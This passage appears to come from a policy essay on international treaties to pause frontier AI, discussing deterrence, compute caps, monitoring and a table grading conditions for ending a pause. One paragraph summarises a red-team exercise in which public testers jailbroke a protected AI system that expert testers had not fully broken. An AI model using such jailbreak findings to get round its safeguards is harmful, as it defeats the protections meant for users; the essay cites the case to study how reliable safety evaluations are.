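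The threat to destroy a rival's data centres may not be believable, because a country that did so would expect to lose its own, and by then much of its economy might depend on them. Kokotajlo accepts that governments would do this only to stop something worse, and that they might let a moderately frightening project continue.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, suggests banning new data centres and letting software improve instead. If the deal failed, countries would need time to build the compute for a race. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that current safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of existing ones. Extra compute could also make it practical to use safer methods that are less efficient. Davidson's version seems better suited to the problem Gan identifies, because it stops the growth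 that shortens the response window, though better software would also help anyone who cheated.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement, but doesn't give the country a reason to keep accepting one as technology, leaders and relative power change. Gan's model partly addresses this by requiring that each country prefer the monitored pause to a race, but it assumes the value of each outcome stays fixed. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

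### Deciding in advance when a limit ends

Even governments that kept their promises could disagree about when to end the pause. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which a new American president favours AI and companies say they have found a safe way to build superintelligence. Other governments are unconvinced but not frightened enough to destroy the data centres, so the United States goes ahead.

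An agreement could reduce this risk by setting the conditions for its own end in advance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for such conditions in earlier treaties and finds almost none. The treaties set a duration or rules for withdrawal, but don't specify what achievement would make them unnecessary. Nuclear treaties hardly need such a clause because nobody expects nuclear weapons to become safe, but a limit on AI needs one because its purpose is to gain time for safety research.

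Finke considers a cap on training compute that governments raise in steps, and grades seven possible conditions for raising it. The grades reflect how well a condition tracks the real danger (accuracy), how easily everyone can agree that it has been met (verifiability), and how much freedom members keep (sovereignty).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
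| None, so the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members agree on a condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

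A fixed end date is easy to check and has often worked, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the last months of the pause preparing to race. If the pause instead ended after a period without incidents, that record would mainly show that the permitted systems are safe, not the more powerful ones that would follow, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

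Withdrawal clauses let each government decide for itself whether it has grounds to leave a treaty. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used another to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many countries still don't recognise its departure.

Progress on safety is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, and it is the hardest to define. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would keep its limits until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. One of its tests is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. A council of experts could judge this, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the council's view.

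A narrower test would leave less to argue about but could be wrong. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Countries that relaxed a treaty's limit based on the first result would have done so too soon.

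Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but this ranking depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The American and Chinese governments have shown no such fear in their talks so far. Less worried governments would care more about the other three criteria, which favour a fixed date, and so would choose the condition that least reflects the danger.

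Finke recommends a limit lasting five years, during which a new organisation would propose standards for relaxing it, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The plan borrows from the Vienna Convention on ozone, which postponed hard decisions until scientists knew more, but the AI limit would apply from the start. If members couldn't agree on the standards in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

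In Gan's model, the notice period would work less well as the pause went on. By month 32, a follower would need only about four months to catch up in secret. If it gave notice, its rival could use those four months to prepare, so by leaving openly the follower would give up the whole head start it might gain by cheating.

The five-year deadline also favours whichever country wants to restart, because it only has to refuse an extension. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the deepest planned cut would happen unless two-thirds of members voted to stop it. If an AI limit used that rule with only two decisive members, either could keep the limit in place forever, so a government that expected to lead in AI would probably not sign. A limit that continued by default but let either country leave with notice would be easier to accept, though it would last only as long as both preferred it to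 a race.
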